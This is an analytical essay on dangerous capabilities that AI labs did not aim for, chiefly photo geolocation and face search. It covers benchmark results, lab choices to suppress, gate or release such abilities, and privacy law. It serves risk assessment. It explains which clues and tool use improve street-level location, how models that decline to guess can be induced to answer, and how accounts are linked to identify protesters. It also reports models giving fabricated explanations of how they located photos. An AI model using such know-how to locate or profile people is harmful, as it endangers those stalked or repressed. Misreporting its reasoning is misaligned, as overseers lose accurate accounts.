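# Dangerous Capabilities That AI Labs Did Not Aim For: Suppressing, Gating or Releasing Them, with Lessons from Face Search

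## What counts as an untargeted dangerous capability

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from broad data and can do many tasks, including some that their developers never set out to teach. For example, given a photo of a woman outside a café, posted without a caption, many current models can attempt to work out who she is and where she is. Their makers did not build them for face search (finding a person's name by matching the face against a database of faces) or for photo geolocation (working out where a photo was taken from what it shows). Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026), a report by a London campaign group, counts geolocation among the "most surprising" capabilities of the newest systems.

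Both abilities have good and bad uses. A blind person may want to know who has just come into the room, and a stalker may want the address of the café. A lab that finds such an ability in its model therefore has to choose whether to remove it, restrict it or leave it alone. Companies with face search technology have had to make the same choice for two decades. Their launches, withdrawals, lawsuits and penalties are the closest thing there is to a test of each option.

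### How captions teach a model names and places

The clearest early case is CLIP, an image model that OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). The researchers collected 400 million images from the web, along with their accompanying text. One half of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other half turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. The researchers trained the model to match images to their captions in large batches. After each batch, they adjusted it to move the numbers for true pairs closer together and those for false pairs further apart.

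The captions indirectly determined which features of a picture the model learned to pick up, without anyone specifying them. The caption of a photo from a film premiere usually names the actor, and that of a holiday photo usually names the town. A model that links a face to a name, or a style of roof tile to a region, matches more captions correctly, so training strengthens these links along with those for everyday objects such as dogs and bicycles.

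Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, acquire untargeted capabilities in a similar way. A system card is the report a lab publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes a VLM that was first trained to predict the next word in a document, using text and images from the internet and licensed sources. When the next word is a person's name or a city, a model that recognises the face or street in the image predicts that word better.

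OpenAI's researchers "noticed during the development" of CLIP that it recognised many places, an ability they had not set out to build. To measure it, they took a standard set of photos with known coordinates, used CLIP to match each photo to the most similar of one million reference images, and copied that image's coordinates. This placed 13.9% of the photos within 1 km of their true location, compared with 16.9% for the best specialised geolocator in their comparison.

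To test face recognition, the researchers showed CLIP photos of celebrities and gave it a fixed list of names to choose from. With 100 names on the list, CLIP picked the right one for 59.2% of the photos, compared with 1% for random guessing. With 1,000 names, it got 43.3%. Commercial celebrity recognisers did better, but the researchers had given CLIP no special set of labelled faces. These results don't show that CLIP could name a stranger, because celebrities appear in many captioned photos and the right answer was always on the list. The researchers nevertheless forecast that, as models improved, the models would need fewer images of a person to connect the face with the name.

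### The definition and its neighbours

An untargeted capability is an ability that appears in a model although its developer did not train specifically for it. It is dangerous if somebody could use it to do serious harm to others, even if it also does good. An ability can be untargeted even if training rewards it. CLIP's training rewarded the model for connecting faces with names whenever a caption contained a name, but OpenAI did not choose the data or the training goal with faces in mind. A workable test is whether the training would have been different if the developer had not cared about the ability. CLIP's training would have been the same, so its ability to connect faces with names was untargeted.

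A targeted capability would not exist if its developer had not aimed for it. Clearview AI, whose face search has since brought it before courts and regulators, built its matcher specifically to identify people. *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses* (Cox, 2026) describes a geolocation counterpart, Raven (formerly GeoSpy), which police can use to work out which Airbnb or Zillow property an interior photo shows.

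An untargeted capability need not be a surprise, because a lab may foresee a side effect and go ahead anyway. A team that teaches a model to read text in photos for blind users can expect it to read name badges and number plates too. If reading badges and plates played no part in the training choices, the ability is untargeted, even though the team accepted it in advance.

A latent ability is one that a model already has but shows only with better prompting or with tools such as web search. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example. Getting a model to write out its intermediate steps improved its answers to mathematical word problems, but only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or more. A lab that tested such a model before anyone thought of the technique would have underestimated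 its ability to solve these problems. "Latent" describes when an ability is discovered, so both targeted and untargeted abilities can be latent.

Misuse of an intended feature is also different. If someone uses that text reader to read a neighbour's post, the model is doing what its developer trained it to do. Only the user's purpose is wrong, and testing the model for unknown skills would not have revealed the problem.

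### Whether such abilities arrive without warning

In 2022 and 2023, researchers argued about whether "emergent" abilities improve sharply as models grow, which partly determines how much notice a lab gets. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes this sense of "emergent" from, among other meanings, the claim that a model can do things nobody specifically trained it for. An untargeted capability can arrive sharply or slowly.

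Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. OpenAI's GPT-3 language models (2020) scored near zero on three-digit addition across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Its developers suspected the architecture was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance on that test through scale, without the design change they had proposed.

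In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model with N parameters gets each token (here, each digit of an answer) right with probability p = exp(−(N/c)^α), where c and α are constants and α is negative. As N grows, p rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer has L digits and earns credit only when every digit is right, the expected score is about p^L. For five digits, a p of 0.5 gives a score of 3%, a p of 0.8 gives 33%, and a p of 0.95 gives 77%. If the score is instead the number of wrong digits, L(1 − p), the same models average 2.5, 1 and 0.25 errors, which looks like gradual progress. The p^L formula assumes that the digits are independent. Schaeffer et al. acknowledge that they aren't, but the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

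Real results fitted the argument well. Scoring GPT-3's arithmetic by individual digits removed the jump, and testing on more questions showed that even the small models beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities.

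That conclusion was premature. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two exam-style benchmarks. Even on continuous scores, such as the probability of the correct answer, performance rose sharply only after the training loss, the model's average prediction error, had fallen below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting point and found that their ability to add longer numbers than those in training clustered into high and low groups. The chance of success can therefore rise gradually with size even though any single model either has the ability or lacks it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also reports abrupt, randomly timed gains within training, though in models of at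 most 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October of that year, still presents the suddenness as contested.

The dispute matters less for advance warning than it seemed to, because a smooth curve helps a lab only if the lab is already plotting it. CLIP's skill with faces grew without any leap, and its score on the 100-name list ran from about 53% to 59% across the four versions that OpenAI compared. A lab that had not thought to test faces would have missed this growth. Wei and colleagues made the same point about language models, writing that researchers probably do not know the full range of tasks the models can perform. *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale* (2024) notes that researchers can forecast training loss well but mostly cannot forecast specific skills, even those they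 already test.

Real uses can be all-or-nothing too. A stalker can do little with a guess that is 40 km off, but a lot with one that finds the right street. So even if a model's median distance error (the distance within which half of its guesses fall) shrinks steadily, the public may see a sudden jump in what the model can do. Sensible precautions are to score small models on continuous measures and to retest old models when a new prompting method or tool appears.

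### Hard cases

Researchers have repeatedly taken a general model and trained it further to locate photos. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes a number of such attempts with models that handle both text and images, and *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (2026) examines what CLIP learns from such training. The resulting geolocator is targeted, because whoever did the extra training wanted it, but the ability it grew out of in the general model was not. Whether geolocation counts as targeted therefore depends on the developer and the training run. A modest geolocation score for the general model also shouldn't reassure the lab that built it much if outsiders can train the model further.

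Hacking is harder to classify. The best-known example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking skill. Writing and repairing software takes much of the same knowledge as breaking into it, and a programmer who understands a memory error well enough to fix it is some way towards exploiting it. Only someone who has seen the training tasks can apply the counterfactual test here. The skill is targeted if the lab set security exercises and rewarded working attacks, even if the purpose was defence, and untargeted, though unsurprising, if the model practised only on ordinary programming. This is a real weakness in the definition, because outsiders without a record of those tasks have to take the lab's word for which it was.

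An ability that a lab predicted but did not want still counts as untargeted. OpenAI had published its forecast about faces and names in 2021, so when it prepared GPT-4V two years later, a model that could name people was no surprise. The definition does not depend on surprise because it is hard to prove what a lab expected, whereas there are records of its data and training goals. Requiring surprise would also favour labs that avoided thinking ahead. However, a lab that predicts an ability can have tests and safeguards ready before training ends.

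An untargeted ability can also become a targeted one. OpenAI built a dataset of photos from 211 countries and territories to measure how well CLIP recognized places, and made it one of the 27 datasets on which it compared models. Once researchers track a score, they may start choosing training methods that raise it, which makes the ability a goal for later models.

### What a lab owes once it knows

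A lab cannot fairly be held responsible for a dangerous ability that no reasonable test would have found. Once the lab has found it, though, releasing the model is a deliberate act, and the lab has to deal with the ability even if it never intended to create it.

If a lab's duty covered only the dangerous capabilities it knew about, a lab that tested widely would take on more obligations than a careless one. The duty therefore has to include a reasonable search. For abilities like these, the search need not take much imagination, because users' ordinary questions can serve as tests. When OpenAI sampled the questions that early users put to GPT-4V, a fifth were general requests about an image, such as "what", "where" or "who is this?".

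A lab may also know that a model has an ability without knowing whether releasing it will add harm, since existing tools may already do the same thing. Knowledge of what models can do also goes out of date. In 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that geolocation could expose people who did not want their whereabouts known, but observed that GPT-4V generally could not locate a photo more precisely than the city. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reported a median distance error of 37 km for its best model, with nearly a quarter of photos placed within 1 km.

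The absence of intent makes a lasting difference to the engineering, because removing an untargeted capability may also weaken abilities that the lab did intend. A company can switch off a purpose-built face matcher and lose only the matcher. But Anthropic attributes its newest models' large gain in working out where photos were taken to better world knowledge and better vision, which also make the models useful.

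### Suppress, gate, open release

Suppressing a capability means making it unavailable to every user, by removing it, training the model to refuse, or not shipping it. Gating it means offering it only to approved users or for approved purposes. Releasing it openly means letting anyone use it, through a public product or downloadable weights.

A lab can suppress, gate and release capabilities in the same model. In 2023 OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse requests to name people, and reported that it refused more than 98% of them in internal tests. OpenAI left city-level geolocation available. It also gated the whole system for some months. Until its public release in September, the system was available only to over a thousand developers and other testers, and to blind and low-vision users of an app called Be My Eyes, a group that grew from nearly 200 people to 16,000. Some of those users asked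 to know what the people around them looked like. OpenAI planned to let the app describe faces without naming people, which would suppress part of a capability and release the rest.

That compromise shows why the options lie on a scale. A model that refuses such requests 98% of the time only partly suppresses the capability. A public model with classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block certain requests, falls between gating and open release. Anthropic added some in 2026 to stop misuse for surveillance and weapons work, but they let a holidaymaker's question through only to the extent that they can distinguish it from a pursuer's. A lab can also vary the precision of an answer, for example by telling any user the country but never the street.

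Open-weight models are at the open end of the range of release options, since anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters. OpenAI published CLIP's weights with a notice that surveillance and facial recognition were out of scope. The notice placed no technical limits on how people used the weights, and other researchers later built geolocators from CLIP. A lab that has misjudged the risk can tighten access to a model it hosts on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

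## How well general models locate photographs

The best general models of late 2026 usually name the right country for an outdoor photo. They place 40% to 50% of ordinary photos within 25 km of the correct location, and about 20% to 25% within 1 km. These figures vary a great deal with the kind of photo, the tools the model has and the scoring method.

### What a model draws on

Radu Casapu is the 2025 world champion of GeoGuessr, an online game where players guess the location of Google Street View scenes. He explained to Georgia Tech, where he studies, how he located one scene by combining clues that would not have been enough alone. A white house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees that looked like eucalyptus narrowed it to northern Portugal or Galicia. He chose Galicia because the signposts were flat and wide, a type common in Spain but not in Portugal.

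*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) collected 800 such explanations, covering 500 scenes, from Casapu and two other top players. The players cited infrastructure such as poles and bollards most often, followed by vegetation and architecture. They cited written language less than a quarter as often as infrastructure, so a photo with no readable sign can still contain many clues to its location.

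Models seem to use much the same clues. Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) built PIGEON, a specialised geolocator, by training OpenAI's CLIP further, then mapped which parts of an image influenced it most. These included plants, road markings, utility poles and signs, although it had not been taught to look for them. PIGEON did best in crowded places, with a median error under 10 km for the most densely populated fifth of its test locations. Tunnels, forests, open water and indoor scenes were among the hardest. Even so, a related model the team trained on Flickr and Wikipedia photos located a picture of someone drinking from a red cup to within 13 km.

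A clue is useful only to a model that knows enough about the world to interpret it. Anthropic gives the example of a photo of a pub called the Stag's Head. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both focused on a better-known pub of that name in New Zealand, and answered Melbourne and Wellington. Claude Mythos 5 combined the name with other details in the picture and correctly chose Cape Town.

A model's explanation of how it located a photo is much less reliable than its answer. Talreja and colleagues found that some explanations cited signs in languages that did not appear in the photo, or described checking Google Maps when the model had no tools. They also scored how closely each explanation matched an expert's, out of 100. Experts' explanations averaged 57 when compared with one another, and the best model scored 44. Small open-weight models scored 22 to 29, not far above the 18 for a language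 model that was given the location but not the photo. James Hays, one of the researchers, suspects that models recognise the place first and then look for evidence to support it. If he is right, a lab cannot learn which clues to obscure by asking the model how it found the place.

### What image tools and web search add

Some systems let a model zoom in on details, turn the camera, or search the web for a shop name, with mixed results. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in an offline copy of Street View, where a model could rotate, zoom and walk from one panorama to the next. Each model had 40 steps to gather evidence before answering. The four best models hardly walked. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest, scored 4,352 out of 5,000 on scenes from championship matches when it could walk and 4,646 when it could not. For most models, the main drawback of walking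 was that it used up steps.

Web search improved the scores of 7 of 13 models on the championship scenes, but only 4 of 13 on a second set of locations. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, nearly doubled its championship score with search, largely because it stopped declining to answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash used up its steps searching and scored zero on all 42 championship scenes.

Models can learn to use tools better. The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open source AI geolocation to near parity* describes GeoVista, a geolocator that a research team built from an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters. The team first trained the model on 2,000 worked examples of reasoning and tool use, then gave it 12,000 practice examples, with a higher reward for naming the right city than for naming only the right province or country. On the team's own test set, GeoVista named the right country for 93%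 of images and the right city for 73%.

Tests without tools, such as Anthropic's, therefore probably understate what a determined user could achieve with the same model. The size of the gap depends on how well the model uses its tools, and just turning on web search can make the results worse.

### How to score a guess

Every test starts from the distance between the guess and the true location. The game GeoGuessr turns this distance into points, and Haas and colleagues worked out the approximate formula for its world map by recording results from play:

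score = 5000 · e^(−d/1492.7)

Here d is the error in kilometres. An error of 0.5 km scores 4,998 points and an error of 5 km scores 4,983, so finding the right street rather than just the right town adds 15 points. An error of 200 km still scores 4,373 points, and one of 2,000 km scores 1,309. The score distinguishes well between countries and continents, which suits the game, but it is almost no use for judging whether a model could lead someone to a particular house.

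Bellingcat, a group of investigators who verify photos and videos from public sources, designed a different score for this reason. Postma and Ramalho (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* that it runs from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale, so every tenfold reduction in error adds the same number of points. Cutting an error from 5 km to 500 m adds as many points as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km. On the GeoGuessr scale, the first improvement adds 15 points and the second about 1,260.

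A simpler measure is the share of guesses that fall within a fixed distance. Researchers commonly use 1 km for the street, 25 km for the city, 200 km for the region and 750 km for the country. Median distance error is also common, but it can hide what matters most for privacy. A model that is 5 km off on all ten photos in a test has a much lower median error than one that is 100 m off on four and 2,000 km off on the other six, but only the second model locates any photo to within 1 km.

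| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average GeoGuessr score | 4,983 | 2,786 |
| Median distance error | 5 km | 2,000 km |
| Share within 1 km | 0% | 40% |

Model A scores far better on the first two measures but never finds the right street. Model B would be more useful to someone trying to find where a person lives, if they could check its guesses.

### Results from 2025

In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4V generally could not locate a photo more precisely than its city. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four sets of photos. The most accurate, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, placed 61% of photos within 1 km in a set chosen to resemble social media posts, but only 23% and 19% in two sets of Flickr photos. It did worst on a sample of 500 street views from around the world,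 placing 12% within 100 km.

The 61% is real evidence of a privacy problem, but it comes from photos that are relatively easy to locate. About 85% of the photos in that set contain text, and roughly half are from the United States. The sample may also have been small. The full set has 1,000 photos, but all 25 models' results on it are whole percentages, which suggests that the models were tested on only about 100 photos. Sampling error alone would then be about ten percentage points either way.

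Bellingcat started its own tests in June 2025 with 25 of its team's holiday photos, taken on every continent, in both cities and remote countryside. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, while Google Lens, an image search tool, beat most of the other models. Bellingcat repeated the test in August with 24 models and tools, scoring each answer from 0 to 10. It dropped five photos that it had published in the meantime.

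*Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, which the investigative journalism network GIJN reprinted from Bellingcat, reports that Google's AI Mode now came first and that GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high. o4-mini-high had identified the city street in a photo with skyscrapers in the background, but GPT-5 in "Thinking" mode chose the wrong country. For a photo of a hotel and a Ferris wheel by the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, most older models had recognised the country but not the town. The GPT-5 versions put the beach in France, and only AI Mode named Noordwijk. Bellingcat also tried five of the hardest photos on GPT-5 Pro, which cost €200 a month, and found it no more accurate than o4-mini-high.

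Twenty photos are too few to rank 24 systems reliably, but the GPT-5 result is a reason not to assume that each new model will locate photos better than the last. A developer that isn't aiming for an ability may weaken it without noticing, for instance while making a model faster, and may restore it just as unintentionally in the next version. A lab therefore has to test each release.

### Results from 2026

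Anthropic's September 2026 test is much larger. Its researchers took 6,000 photos with precise location records from a public Flickr collection, balanced them by continent, and hid the location data from the models. The models had no tools and could not search for matching images.

| Model | Median distance error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
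| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |

Mythos Preview's median error is about a fifth of Opus 5's, but its share within 1 km is only about a third higher, so much of its advantage comes from making fewer wild guesses. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 have almost the same median error, yet Kimi K3 places far more photographs within 1 km, the measure that matters most to someone in hiding. Anyone could download Kimi K3, and on that measure it was only slightly behind Opus 5, one of Anthropic's stronger models.

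The researchers had removed images that nobody could place, such as close-ups and vector art, so the success rate on everything people post would be lower. They also tested the models separately on photos from after their training data ended and found a similar spread of results, which makes it unlikely that the original results came mainly from memorized images.

Bellingcat then tested Anthropic's claims independently. In October 2026, Postma and Ramalho gave each system 52 photos that had never appeared online, chosen to be harder than those in the earlier rounds, and asked for one set of coordinates per photo. The systems included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Mistral, the open-weight Kimi, and two specialised geolocators. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top systems placed more than half of the photos within 25 km of the true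 location, and several placed at least 10 within 1 km.

Ten out of 52 is 19%, which fits Anthropic's results, although with so few photos the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 32%. The agreement still gives those results some support, because Bellingcat has no model to promote and used photos that could not have been in any training set. Postma and Ramalho concluded that the models had improved markedly but that none came close to reliably finding the exact spot. That is a serious limitation for an investigator, who has to be right before publishing, but it matters less to someone who can go to the place and check.

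Mao and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy at street level when they asked models to name places rather than give coordinates. The five best models named the right country in 81% to 89% of the scenes where they were asked for it, but the right street in only three to five of the 11 scenes (27% to 45%) where they were asked for that.

### Whether the best models are superhuman

In its September report, Anthropic described its best models as "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". It had no human results on its own photos, so it used results from Haas and colleagues, who had entered PIGEON in 458 GeoGuessr matches. The median error was 151 km for players in the top division (the best 0.01%), 174 km for the division below and 1,714 km for Gold Division, which Anthropic treats as casual players. By this comparison, Mythos Preview's error of 37 km is well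 below the top division's, and Opus 5 is about level with the second division.

The comparison is weak, as Anthropic partly acknowledges. The players saw Street View scenes, whereas the models saw Flickr photos, which show whatever someone chose to photograph. The players could also turn around and had at least 15 seconds to move about, which gave them more information than a single still image. On the other hand, GeoGuessr makes its rounds harder as a match goes on. PIGEON's error was larger in these matches than its 44 km on ordinary test scenes, and the harder rounds probably increased the human players' errors too. Nobody has measured whether these differences favour the humans or the models overall.

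Experts have done slightly better than general models on the same scenes. In the study by Talreja and colleagues, Casapu named the right country for 97.3% of his scenes, and the other two experts did so for 96.7% and 90.0%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 91.2%, higher than one of the three experts. However, country accuracy is a coarse test, and the experts sometimes used a compass that the models didn't have. The models also dated from 2025 or earlier.

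Mao and colleagues used newer models and a finer measure. They took 42 rounds from the GeoGuessr World Cup finals of 2023 and 2024 and compared each model's guess with the better of the two finalists' guesses in each round. The humans averaged 4,770 points and Opus 4.8 averaged 4,352. The comparison favored the humans by using the better of two guesses and by giving them a map to click on, but they had only a minute per round, while the models could take up to 40 steps. With walking disabled, Opus 4.8 came within 124 points of the finalists, a gap that could be due to chance with so few rounds.

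The best players therefore probably still had a small edge on street scenes over the general models in these two studies. Neither study included Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which did far better than Opus 5 in Anthropic's own test. Casapu told Georgia Tech that perhaps only a handful of players could still beat the top models, and that soon none might.

Specialised systems had reached this level earlier. PIGEON won all six of its matches against one of the world's leading professionals in 2023, although Talreja and colleagues doubt that it was better than the best humans. Models built for other purposes now come close to this level, and anyone with a subscription can use them.

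World champions are also a poor comparison for a lab deciding what to do about the ability. Few people who want to locate a stranger have a champion to ask, and most would do no better than the Gold Division players, whose median error was more than four times Kimi K3's. Professional investigators, by contrast, may spend hours comparing a photo with maps and satellite images, and none of these tests compares models with them on the same photos. The evidence indicates that the best models far exceed ordinary people and roughly match expert players at quick guesses, but it doesn't show that they surpass a patient professional.

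### What the benchmarks reward by accident

Many standard tests understate how well general models perform compared with specialised geolocators. Specialised systems learn from, or search through, a large stock of reference photos with known locations. The simplest just copy the coordinates of the most similar photo, as OpenAI did when it tested CLIP. If the person who took a test photo also contributed to the stock, the system can find a match through that person's camera, habits and the places they usually visit, without recognising the location.

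*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked five popular benchmarks for test photos by photographers whose work was also in the reference data. In four of them, these made up between 56% and 98% of the test photos. The fifth had none, but only 198 people had taken its photos, so a few photographers could sway the results.

To measure the effect, the researchers rebuilt the reference data for two benchmarks without the test photographers' photos. They also made comparison versions with a similar number of photos removed at random, in case the smaller size alone made a difference. On a large street-view benchmark, a specialised system called PLONK named the right country for 73% of photos with the random version and 47% with the test photographers removed. On a Flickr benchmark, the share of photos that a system called GeoRanker placed within 1 km fell from 25% to 12%.

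The general models used no reference photos, so their results did not change, and they rose to the top of both rankings. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right country for 66% of the street views and located 24% of the Flickr photos to within 1 km. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 58% and 17%.

The same pattern appeared even when the researchers left GeoRanker's database unchanged. GeoRanker beat Gemini by 6 percentage points on photos by people in the database and lost by 9 points on photos by people who were not. Most people who post a picture have never contributed to such a database. For them, a general chatbot was more likely than the specialised tool to find the street, so the older rankings were wrong about which posed the greater risk.

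General models might also have an unfair advantage if they had memorised the test photos during training. Jiang and colleagues checked for this by counting guesses that were almost exactly right. On the Flickr benchmark, about 0.5% of the two general models' guesses fell within 10 m of the true location, compared with 14% for a specialised system whose database contained some of the test photos. Direct recall of coordinates therefore explains very little of the general models' success, though they may have seen other pictures of the same places.

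In the street-view benchmark, 274 of the 5,000 photos on which the researchers compared all the systems had GPS coordinates printed visibly in the image. Gemini placed about 350 of the 5,000 within 1 km, so it could have located most of those by reading the coordinates. A small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, placed 4.4% of the photos within 1 km but only 4.9% within 25 km. Such a small increase suggests that the model was reading coordinates where they were printed and otherwise guessing badly, rather than recognising places.

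By contrast, missing answers can make a model look less capable than it is. Across all 23 models that Mao and colleagues tested, 46% of attempts at the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model declined to guess or ran out of steps. On the researchers' second set of 80 locations, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points overall, but 4,324 on the scenes it answered. GPT-5.4 answered every time and averaged 4,221. GPT-5.2 may have answered only the easier scenes, so this doesn't prove that it was better at locating them. But a lab that saw only the low average could easily conclude that the model lacked an ability that a user might find by persuading it to guess more often.

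## Why inference from public photographs can cause harm

The 6,000 photos in Anthropic's test were already public, because their owners had put them on Flickr. A model that locates one of them hasn't broken into anything, and a patient person with a map might have reached the same answer. The argument that this can still cause harm goes as follows:

1. Much of what protects people is the cost of finding and combining public facts about them.
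2. Models cut that cost sharply.
3. Some of those who gain will stalk, harass or repress others.
4. So a model can cause harm without revealing any secret.

Anthropic argues that what protects people from an intelligence agency that wants to find them "is not secrecy so much as cost". Much of the data is free online or cheap to buy, but analysts who can search it and connect the pieces are scarce and expensive. US courts have used this idea since the 1980s.

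### Protection through obscurity

The leading case concerned Charles Medico. Pennsylvania's crime commission had described his family's company as dominated by organised crime, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for Medico's "rap sheet", its record of a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. According to FIRE's *United States Department of Justice et al. v. Reporters Committee*, they wanted only the entries that were already on the public record.

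The FBI refused, and in 1989 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal. The Department of Justice's *Compiled FOIA Decisions (Received January-June 1989)* summarises the ruling as finding that people have a strong privacy interest in "compiled, computerized information located in a single clearinghouse", even when the arrest records behind the file are public. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press recounts that the FBI released the files of Medico's brothers Phillip and Samuel after they died, but withheld the file of the brother who was still alive.

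People have this protection, known as practical obscurity, when facts about them are public but hard to find and combine. Schulz, in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, explains the legal version, which holds that details in criminal court records can be so hard to locate that the law should recognise a person's interest in keeping the collected details from the public. The drawback in this case was that the protection kept out journalists looking into alleged corruption.

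Aggregation, a related idea, means combining facts that each reveal little into a record that reveals a lot. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court considered phone company records of 12,898 locations for one robbery suspect over 127 days, which police had obtained without a warrant. The Court held that obtaining them was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. A long record of someone's movements reveals their family, political, religious and sexual ties. In the past, following a suspect for so long had been "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", and people could reasonably rely on that.

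The government objected that the records were imprecise because they placed the phone only within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles (roughly 0.3 to 10 km²). The Court replied that police could combine the records with other information to deduce where the suspect had been, and that inference does not excuse a search. A circle with a radius of 1 km covers about 3 km², so a model that locates a photo to within 1 km is about as precise as the records in *Carpenter*.

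In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Court extended this protection to two hours of location data held by Google, pointing out that even one trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer can expose something private.

These rulings support the claim that the time and money needed to track people protect them, but they apply to photos only by analogy. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* restrict the police, whereas a former partner using a chatbot needs no warrant. Photos also differ because the person who posts one chooses to do so, whereas the Court stressed that phone users do not really choose to share their location, since a phone creates the records just by being on.

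### Whether a public photo carries a privacy claim

The best objection to the argument's starting point is that a person who chooses to show a picture to the whole world cannot complain when somebody looks at it closely. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1983, when it ruled in *United States v. Knotts* that a driver on public roads had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements, because he had revealed them to anyone who wanted to look.

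In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argues that privacy depends on the norms of the setting in which people share information. She rejects the assumption that information is either private or free for any use. Norms of appropriateness govern which information suits the setting, and norms of distribution govern who may pass it to whom, and on what conditions. A flow of information has contextual integrity when it respects both kinds of norm, and it violates privacy when it breaks either. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a doctor who consults a colleague about a diagnosis and might share the patient's symptoms and family history, but not the patient's name.

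On this view, a woman who posts a picture of her new haircut, taken by her kitchen window, has shared the haircut with her followers. If a stranger works out her street from the view behind her, he has obtained information about her home under conditions she never accepted. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) describe the danger in these terms in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* Models can often extract a sensitive location, down to the street, from a casually shared photo, which may be more detail than the person agreed or meant to share.

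Even a critique of the theory, *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, acknowledges that it may now be the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science, and that it can explain how people keep privacy interests in public. But the theory is harder to apply to raw data. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, notes that bare GPS coordinates seem to have no meaning, and so escape the theory's norms. The background of a photo has the same problem, because nobody has a norm about who may look at roof tiles. People do have norms about who may know where a woman lives, so it makes more sense to apply the norms to the address that a model infers from the tiles than to the tiles themselves.

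A more serious difficulty is that norms change. If everyone assumes that a model can locate any photo, posting one may start to look like consent. That has not happened yet, since most people, according to Privacy International, do not know that widely available tools can do this. The Supreme Court also resisted this kind of change in *Chatrie*, writing that a new technology should not alter what people had reasonably thought they could withhold from the government.

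The objection also assumes that the person in the photo posted it. Friends, schools and employers often post pictures of other people. And someone who posted a holiday album in 2012 could not have accounted for an ability that did not yet exist. The objection therefore applies strongly only to people who post their own photos and know what current models can do with them.

### How far models reduce the cost

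Anthropic measured the saving most directly with a test of account linking, which means working out which accounts on different platforms belong to the same person. The people were fictional, and a model wrote their posts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. The posts were set in two invented protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. The test had 200 tasks at three levels of difficulty. The models being tested also had to sort people into categories, such as targets, their close associates and bystanders.

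Anthropic scored the answers with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of a model's predicted links that are correct, and R is the share of real links that it finds. If there are 16 real links and a model predicts 10 links, of which 8 are correct, P is 0.8, R is 0.5, and F1 is about 0.62.

Claude Mythos Preview scored highest at both linking accounts and sorting people. The open-weight Kimi K3 linked accounts about as well as the best models on the easy and medium tasks, but fell behind on the hard ones, where people had taken more care to avoid being traced. It matched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 at sorting people.

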